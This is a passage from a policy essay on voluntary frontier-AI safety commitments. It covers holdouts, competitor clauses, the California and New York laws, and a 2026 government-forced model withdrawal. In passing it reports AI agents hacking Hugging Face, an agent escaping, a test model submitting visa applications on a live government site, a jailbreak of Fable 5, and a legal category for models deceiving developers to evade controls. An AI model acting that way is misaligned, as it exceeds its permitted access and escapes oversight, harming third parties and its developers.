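Larger, better-known companies were more likely to be members, and so were companies that polluted more than their peers. The second pattern is adverse selection. Poor performers join a programme because membership makes them look like everyone else, which benefits them more than it benefits companies with clean records.

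Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in the simpler statistical models they improved more slowly. That difference stopped being statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than non-members.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members continued at about their old pace. One possible reason is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, a voluntary regime could do some good by putting pressure on companies that stay out, but comparing members with non-members would understate its benefits.

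Members may have reported their emissions more honestly than nonmembers and so appeared to pollute more. The study's statistical models also explained only a small part of the variation in improvement, and emissions data can't show whether members had fewer accidents.

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, drew on this research and later studies of the programme. He treated adverse selection as one of three main challenges for self-regulation. The others are moral hazard, where members join and then skip the work, and free riding, where companies benefit when others improve the industry's reputation. All three arise because the whole industry shares much of the harm when self-regulation fails.

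Responsible Care later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its defenders replied that the programme had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says effective programmes share several features, including impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

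### How far the parallel holds

Responsible Care most resembles the Seoul commitments. In both, companies chose their own targets, faced no penalty and joined partly to protect a shared reputation. Zhipu and Mistral signed but did not publish, which is an example of the moral hazard Lenox describes.

Adverse selection is harder to detect in AI. The companies with the best ratings sign the most commitments, whereas the chemical programme attracted the heavier polluters. But the AI ratings rely largely on documents, while King and Lenox measured pollution. A rating of chemical companies' written environmental policies might well have ranked members higher, because they had all adopted the codes. AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, so signatories could have better paperwork than holdouts without being any safer.

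The EU Code is closer to another programme that King and Lenox discuss, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Few companies took part, and the nuclear regulator could act on what the institute found. Once, after the institute shared its assessment of a plant, the regulator carried out its own inspection and ordered a shutdown. The AI Office could play a similar role, but AI developers compete much more fiercely than nuclear power companies did.

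### How much signing explains

Companies published safety frameworks around the Seoul deadline partly because they had signed the commitments. Without that promise, most of the nine signatories that METR added to its list would probably have published later or not at all. The frameworks matter because outsiders can now compare them and complain when a company weakens one.

Signing appears to explain little of the remaining difference between signatories and holdouts. The leading three signatories were ahead before the Code, the others score about as well as the holdouts, and xAI got worse after it signed. Signing may still have affected things outsiders can't see, such as the security of model weights. The AI Office is best placed to check, since it can compare signatories' confidential reports with what Meta must tell it under the AI Act.

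## How a holdout can weaken the commitments of those who signed

A holdout can do harm directly by releasing a dangerous model, which other companies' safeguards cannot affect. It can also make signatories less willing to pay for their own safeguards. Economists have studied both problems for decades, mainly for shared goods such as flood defences and a stable climate. The simplest economic models help show which facts about a holdout matter.

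### How the risks from several developers combine

In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three rules for how individual contributions make up a shared good. Under the ordinary sum rule, everyone's contributions add up. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. If the residents of a low island each maintain a stretch of its sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when several teams look for a vaccine and only one needs to succeed.

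Accidents inside AI companies roughly follow the sum rule, because each company can have its own. In an invented example, five developers each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year without safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them, and one company's accident doesn't affect the others' chances. The chance of at least one accident is 1 minus the product of each developer's chance of getting through the year safely. With four signatories and one holdout, that is 1 − 0.98 × 0.995⁴, or about 3.9%.

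| Holdouts among the five | Chance of at least one accident in a year | Share of the possible benefit achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 3.9% | 79% |
| 2 | 5.4% | 59% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 39% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 19% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 0% |

One holdout removes about a fifth of the benefit, and each further holdout removes about the same amount. The regime survives any single refusal because the four remaining signatures are still worth having.

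The example treats every holdout as having no safeguards and every signatory as keeping its promises, which the records of Meta and Mistral contradict. The risk depends on how many developers lack safeguards, whether or not they signed. Accidents at different developers may also not be independent, since the developers use similar methods and could all miss the same fault.

### When an attacker can choose the model

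Misuse is different because a person who wants help with a cyberattack can try several models. This makes misuse a weakest-link harm, meaning that its likelihood depends on the least protected model available rather than on the average protection across models.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 people look for such help and good safeguards stop 90 of them. If all five developers have safeguards, 10 people get help. If one developer has none, all 100 can get help there, and the other four developers' safeguards prevent nothing.

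The result is less bad if some attackers don't switch. Suppose 60 of the 100 find the unprotected model and the other 40 keep trying the protected ones. Then 64 get help, and the four signatories prevent 36 of a possible 90 cases. Their safeguards still have some value against attackers who are careless or badly informed. But a well-organised group with months to prepare is not careless or badly informed, and it could probably do the most damage.

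The weakest link is the least protected model among those capable of enabling the harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to produce chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. A holdout whose model falls far short of that threshold gives such people little help, however weak its safeguards.

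The same reasoning applies to theft, since a spy agency that wants a capable model can target whichever developer guards its weights least well. In its February 2025 framework update, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem" because one company's precautions are worth much less to society if others don't take them too.

Some encouraging evidence comes from Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989), in which people contributed to a shared good one after another. As theory predicts, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who contributes too little lowers the total for everyone, including himself.

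AI developers have a weaker reason to contribute to safety because a company that skips safeguards saves their full cost but suffers only a small part of the damage when an attacker uses its model. Some developers may also doubt that the danger is real, and they would see no reason to match what others contribute.

Safety research is closer to the best-shot rule. If one company finds a better way to detect jailbreaks and publishes it, every other developer can use it, and a holdout doesn't reduce that benefit. Holdouts would do little harm to a regime that mainly produced shared research.

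### When competition makes signatories leave

So far, the signatories have kept their safeguards regardless of what the holdout did. Competition may lead them to weaken those safeguards, because a holdout can release models sooner and spend less on testing.

A third invented example again has five developers. Signing is worth 5 to a company, in reputation, legal certainty and staff goodwill. It costs 2.5, plus 1 for each holdout that takes some of the company's business.

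| Holdouts | Value of signing | Cost of signing | Net gain for each signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

The signatories stay if there are two holdouts and leave if there are three, because the third refusal makes signing unprofitable for the last two signatories. When one of them leaves, the other has even more reason to follow.

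Such a regime is as hard to start as it is to save, because a company that signs alone faces four holdouts and loses 1.5, while three companies that sign together gain 0.5 each. Governments can help by announcing several signatures at once, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. They could also have a regime take effect only when enough companies have joined, though none of the five regimes appears to include this condition.

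These results depend heavily on the invented numbers. If each holdout reduced a signatory's net benefit by only 0.25, even nine holdouts would not make it withdraw. The example also treats all companies alike, so it is unclear why any would refuse while signing is still profitable. A real holdout presumably values signing less or expects to lose more by signing. A company that valued its signature at 2 would stay out even if everyone else had signed.

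Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied environmental treaties that no outside authority can enforce, so each country takes part only while it is in its own interest. He used two models, one of them a game that countries play repeatedly. In both, when many countries shared the resource, agreements achieved little more than the countries would have achieved without them.

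A country in Barrett's setting may want to leave when many others stay, because it breathes the cleaner air whether or not it contributes. But a company in the invented example wants to leave when few others stay, because it loses customers to its rivals. AI developers probably face both temptations, since they all gain if the industry avoids a disaster, but each would like to release its next model first. At least there are only about a dozen frontier developers, far fewer than the parties to a global climate treaty.

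Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a much harsher contest in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first extremely powerful AI, and each can go faster by skipping precautions. The first to finish wins, and the chance of disaster depends on how careful the winner was. In this model, disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, and when they know more about each other's capabilities. If the last finding is right, publishing test results in a standard format, as the Paris Call proposes, could intensify a race while helping the public.

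The crucial assumption is that the winner takes everything. Today several developers stay in business with models released within months of each other, so a company can be somewhat cautious and survive finishing second. The assumption would become more realistic if AI systems began to do most AI research, because a small lead could then grow quickly.

The EU Code offers a partial test of how strong this pressure is. Half of the twelve frontier developers stayed out of all or part of it, yet the six that accepted the whole Code were all still on the Commission's list in September 2026. Either the holdouts put them at little disadvantage, or the legal certainty outweighed it. But a company under pressure can also remain a signatory and soften its own safety framework, which is much less conspicuous than leaving.

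### Competitor clauses

Some developers' frameworks allow in advance for changes in response to rivals' conduct. OpenAI published the clearest such clause on 15 April 2025 in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, writing that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI attached four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than its rival's.

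Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's adjustment clause drew immediate criticism. The promise to acknowledge any adjustment is a valuable protection because outsiders would know when OpenAI had used the clause. The check on overall risk is a weaker protection because OpenAI carries it out itself.

That check also depends on the kind of harm. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, a second one of similar ability adds fairly little danger. But every additional developer without safeguards adds to the risk of accidents, whatever the others have done. In the first invented example, each one adds well over a percentage point to the yearly risk. A competitor clause is therefore much easier to defend for safeguards against misuse than for those that keep a developer in control of its own systems.

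The clause may not last much longer. In August 2026, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September, it was still working on a framework for its new practices, and does not appear to have issued a replacement since.

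Google DeepMind is less direct. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* says that some of its measures would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* dates the current version to 17 April 2026. The quoted statement describes how risks combine and doesn't by itself allow Google to relax anything. But the previous version included a comparison with other models, under which a careless rival could lower Google's security standard.

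Meta's first framework had a similar feature in its definition of risk. METR quotes Meta as setting its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely. Meta replaced this framework on 8 April 2026 (*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control to the cyber, chemical and biological risks in the old one.

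DeepSeek's release tiers contain the same idea, as does the EU Code's security exemption for models weaker than one that anybody can download.

### Anthropic's revision of 2026

Anthropic changed its commitments more openly than the others. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes itself as a public promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

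Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the science of testing was too immature to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. As an example, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

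According to the policy itself, if one developer paused while careless rivals carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its chance to do useful safety research. In a remark to *Time* quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

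In the current version (3.4, dated 8 July 2026), Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on its competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

1. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer has a significant lead.
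2. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection and delay until it does.
3. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the situation Anthropic fears most, in which it is level with a rival whose safeguards are poor. One careless competitor with a highly capable model is enough to release Anthropic from both commitments to delay. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it did not promise to do so.

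Critics saw the change as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

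Anthropic's revision is the best evidence that competitors can weaken a signatory's commitments, but it is weaker evidence about holdouts, because Anthropic's closest rivals, the other American frontier developers, had all signed at Seoul. Two of Anthropic's three main reasons for it, immature tests and political resistance, would have remained even if every developer in the world had signed.

Anthropic also kept the commitments it could afford, including a promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. It says it put those protections in place alone and at reasonable cost. Competition seems to threaten long pauses and extremely expensive security much more than ordinary filters and tests.

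No company appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment, so its silence is fairly good evidence that it has not made one. Google does not appear to have made a similar promise, so outsiders might not notice if it settled for a rival's level of security. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it was preparing for "has not yet arisen", but it had already weakened its promise five months earlier. A company can therefore react to careless competitors before any of them has compelled it to.

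### What OpenAI did when its rival carried on

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was slowing down, even though its closest rival, Anthropic, was not. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August the company determined that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August Anthropic maintained that it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

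OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also required stricter isolation for experiments and expanded its automated monitoring, which used roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. OpenAI wrote that the work on security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

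OpenAI added safeguards, which a simple theory of competition would not predict. It might have had grounds to consider using its clause because of Moonshot's poorly protected Kimi K3, although it is unclear whether OpenAI would rate that model as high-risk. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the critical threshold and required stronger protections.

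OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The hacking incident had also shown that weak controls could harm other companies and embarrass OpenAI. In the terms of the invented example, these pressures raised the value of caution above 5, so OpenAI could tolerate a rival that kept going.

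The slowdown was also short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after the announcement. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused training and testing of its most capable models again that month after another agent escaped. OpenAI later said this pause came "at a real competitive cost".

By 30 November OpenAI wanted a collective solution. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. Constantin reports that they wanted shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind. They did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

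OpenAI's conduct suggests that a frontier developer will accept weeks of delay for its own reasons but wants other developers to join it in any longer delay. It also shows that developers can race even without holdouts. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, was leaving Anthropic because of what he saw as a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that he considered neither company responsible. Both companies signed all five regimes, but none sets a shared limit on pace, so they can race without breaking their commitments.

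Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That objection would remain even if every American AI developer signed.

### Strict rules for a few or weak rules for all

Those who design an agreement can respond to holdouts by weakening its terms, but a weaker agreement with more members may achieve less than a strict one with fewer. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. They thought that "deep" agreements, which require large changes in behaviour, need more enforcement because cheating on them is more tempting.

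The accident example shows that strict rules for two developers can reduce risk more than weak rules for all five. Suppose all five accept weak rules that cut each one's yearly risk from 2% to 1.5%. The chance of at least one accident in a year falls from 9.6% to 7.3%. If only two accept strict rules that cut their risk to 0.5%, while the other three stay at 2%, the chance falls to 6.8%.

The ranking reverses for misuse, because attackers can choose the least protected model. If two of the five models have excellent safeguards and attackers can freely use the other three, all 100 attackers in the second example can get help. If all five have weak safeguards that stop only 20 in every 100 attackers, 80 get help. Broad participation therefore matters more for misuse, and even a modest minimum standard has some value.

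Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, so tightening the Kyoto Protocol's generous emission limits would not be enough. Trade restrictions could enforce both but might lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommended breaking the problem into linked agreements on individual gases, which suggests separate agreements for separate AI risks.

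AI developers could do something similar. The few companies with the most advanced models could accept strict rules on training and internal use, where each company's accidents are mostly its own. A much simpler rule, such as testing for biological weapons risks before release, could apply to everyone who publishes a capable model. Regimes so far have mostly covered both kinds of risk in one text. The White House accord of 2026 is a good example of the drawback. Its author wanted the whole industry to be able to accept it, and it contains no deadline.

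A small group can also influence companies that never join. Anthropic says its first policy, from September 2023, encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". This is a slight overstatement, since Google DeepMind published its first version eight months later, in May 2024, and METR had introduced the idea before Anthropic tried it. Still, the practice spread from Anthropic to two of its main rivals before the Seoul commitments existed.

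Lawmakers can borrow the text of voluntary commitments, making practices that a few companies chose to adopt compulsory for companies that refused them. GovAI describes the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for later rules in California, New York and the EU. This route is probably the most important way to deal with holdouts from a small regime, although it takes years and depends on legislators.

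Signatories may also win customers. A bank or hospital that is accountable for the software it uses has reason to prefer a supplier with published tests, and the most transparent AI companies in the Stanford-based index sell mainly to businesses. But nobody appears to have shown that signing a safety commitment brings in contracts. If it does, each holdout would lose some cautious customers to the signatories, and the holdouts in the third example would do less harm than they appear to.

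### Which holdouts matter most

Even under the sum rule, a holdout's effect depends heavily on its capability, which a count of signatures ignores. In the accident example with four signatories and one holdout, the signatories achieve 79% of the possible benefit when all five companies are alike. If the holdout instead builds the most advanced systems, with a yearly risk of 10% that safeguards would cut to 2.5%, the signatories achieve only about 41%. If it is a minor company with a yearly risk of 0.2% that safeguards would cut to 0.05%, they achieve about 98%.

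The effects of a refusal are harder to reverse when the company has published its model's weights, because people keep their copies even if it later signs every commitment. The decision to publish a capable model therefore matters more for misuse than the decision to sign.

The remaining question is what kind of harm a regime is meant to prevent:

| Harm or benefit | How contributions combine | Effect of one capable holdout |
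|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of its own system during a test | Sum | Adds its own risk and leaves most of the signatories' benefit |
| An attacker gets help with a cyberattack or biological weapon | Weakest link | Can cancel most of the benefit if the model is easy to obtain |
| Thieves steal the weights of a highly capable model | Close to weakest link | Gives thieves an easier target |
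| Safety research that anyone can use | Close to best shot | Very little |
| Long pauses in development | Depends on competition | Can make signatories unwilling to continue |

The first row needs a qualification because a system that escaped and spread across the internet could harm everybody, including its developer's rivals, and a single failure might be enough to do so. The sum rule describes how likely such a failure is, not how bad it would be.

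By these standards, Amazon's absence from the White House accord is a minor loss, and Google's absence from the Paris Call mainly deprives the public of comparable test results. Moonshot and DeepSeek raise more concern about misuse, but as long as their open models lag behind the signatories' models, the signatories' safeguards keep the newest capabilities away from most attackers.

The most damaging holdout would combine a state-of-the-art model, open weights and few safeguards. No company fits that description at the end of 2026, but a single release could change that. After such a release, Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse would protect the public much less, even if both companies kept every promise they had signed.

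## Laws that bind signers and non-signers alike in the United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act, which binds Meta even though the company refused to sign the Code of Practice. But California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027.

A missing signature therefore matters less on the subjects these laws cover. If xAI had never signed at Seoul, it would still have to publish a framework today. But neither state requires an outside audit of a company's safety controls, so Microsoft's and Amazon's absence from the White House accord still matters on that subject.

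### What California and New York require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, divides the developers it covers into two tiers. A frontier developer has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which almost certainly include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Mistral and some Chinese developers may fall below one of the two thresholds, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to check.

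Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked "adequate specificity", and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the main remaining differences as incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight.

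| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report on each new frontier model | Much the same, plus telling the state who owns the company |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
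| Enforcement | Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties | The Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules and enforce them |

Several of these duties began as voluntary promises. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. Companies had promised something similar at the Seoul summit, but faced no penalty for breaking that promise.

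SB 53 also requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report on a new model by the time it deploys the model. Google could answer complaints about the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by noting that the Seoul text set no deadline, but it could not give that answer under SB 53. Calling the release "experimental" would hardly help, because the statute treats a model as deployed once outsiders can use it, unless they have access mainly to develop or evaluate it.

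The largest promise made at Seoul was to stop developing a dangerous model. SB 53 does not directly require this, but its penalties also apply to a large developer that "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. A large developer that puts a promise to pause in its framework is therefore legally bound by it for as long as it stays there.

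The law gives companies a reason to word their commitments vaguely. The Attorney General can hold a company to a written commitment to pause when its safeguards fall short, but can't enforce a statement like xAI's that it "may" shut a system down. A company can also remove or weaken a commitment it has already made. Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect. It gave reasons other than the law for the change, and the law required only that it publish and explain the new text.

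California's rules on incidents also have a gap. Most events that count as a critical safety incident involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that the hacking of Hugging Face in July was none of these. The EU's Code is stricter because signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

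The fines are tiny for companies of this size. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. A lawsuit from the state would probably hurt a developer's reputation more than its finances. Outsiders can't sue under SB 53, but employees can help the state find violations because the law protects those who report them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

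The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws of this kind. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfered with a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which takes a court or Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department had joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado, which concerns algorithmic discrimination, not catastrophic risk. Pillsbury also described a bipartisan draft bill, released around the start of June, that would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws. The order did not stop New York, where Hochul signed the RAISE amendments more than three months later.

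### Why a broken promise can be riskier than no promise

Consumer protection law gives companies a reason not to make public promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning those likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous chatbots without testing them, but only one had publicly promised that outside experts would test every model. The FTC could pursue that company for deception but would have no such case against the other.

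The FTC could still charge the second company with unfairness, but it would have to show that the chatbot caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by the chatbot's benefits. This is usually much harder than showing that a company broke a promise.

A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to sign nothing, or only something vague. I don't expect this advice to decide whether many companies sign, because those that sell to the public already make plenty of safety claims in their advertising. Some commitments, such as protecting model weights, also have too little bearing on a customer's choice of chatbot to make an easy deception case. And SB 53 removes part of the advantage of silence. A large developer must publish a framework and may not misstate its compliance, though PolicyRisk notes an exception for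 reasonable statements made in good faith.

The FTC is now investigating Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both made many commitments. On 14 October 2026 it sent them civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena that it can use before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the subject was potential consumer protection violations.

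On 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson said, without giving names, that people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC is using its authority over unfair or deceptive practices, but little else is known about its legal basis. Its request for marketing materials suggests that it wants to compare what the companies said with what they did, as a deception case would require. But it has not publicly identified a false statement or said that it is relying on any of the voluntary commitments.

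The serious incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed are a simpler explanation for their trouble than the number of commitments they signed. Meta had also disclosed a serious incident, and the FTC has not confirmed sending it a subpoena, but Meta's incident may have been less serious, or its case may come later. Politics is another possible explanation. Curi wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to bear out the company's warning to investors about disproportionate government scrutiny.

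On the same day as the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. A company can face such a suit for telling customers its product is safe, whether or not it has signed a voluntary safety commitment.

### A voluntary testing programme and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary testing programme for AI models with advanced hacking abilities. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out how it should work:

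1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests.
2. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

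The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security, a legal commentary site, argued that Trump could not have created one without Congress or an existing statute, and that the courts would have stopped him. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raised the concern that the programme could have gaps if major developers declined to take part.

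Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department found a statute it could use. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. On 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours the next morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government then gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

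That afternoon the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from the two models, even those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The White House and Anthropic disagree about whether the directive was necessary. David Sacks, the White House adviser, says in Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that the administration asked Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

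Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran this test itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive whom Anthropic had shown the report, also thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. Officials may have known more than they disclosed. Nolan cites a Semafor report that they suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the jailbreak, though their evidence is not public.

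The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocked the technique over 99% of the time. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Lutnick also reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to keep these commitments. They therefore carry a sanction that the White House and Seoul commitments never had.

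### What "voluntary" means when refusal can be punished

OpenAI was next, limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

Conner (2026), in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made the full argument earlier in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress. He argued that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company that has watched the government switch off a rival's best model can't treat the next request as optional. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the right, reached nearly the same conclusion.

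A company can cooperate with the government before a release and still lose its model afterwards. Anthropic lost its model three days after release, although a source close to the company told Axios that it had notified the government several times beforehand and that nobody had objected. The government said it penalised Anthropic for refusing a later request. The dispute was not over the testing programme, which agencies had until August to design.

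"De facto licensing" still seems a fair description for the few companies with models this capable. An administration official told Axios that anything at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government first. The arrangement is worse than a licence in one respect, because a licence has published conditions, while the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to release it.

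A useful test of whether a commitment is voluntary is whether a company is penalised for refusing it. By December 2025, Mistral had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, and no government appears to have penalised it. By that test, the Seoul commitments are voluntary, but the June programme is not, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI.

The official labels "mandatory" and "voluntary" have become a poor guide to whether AI companies must comply. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications on a live State Department website. The Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force, responded that all AI companies must report such incidents and repair the harm. Its statement called this an obligation but specified no enforcement or penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).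 About a week later, three federal agencies published what they called voluntary practices for handling incidents during training (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The testing programme is also voluntary, but a company has good reason to fear refusing.

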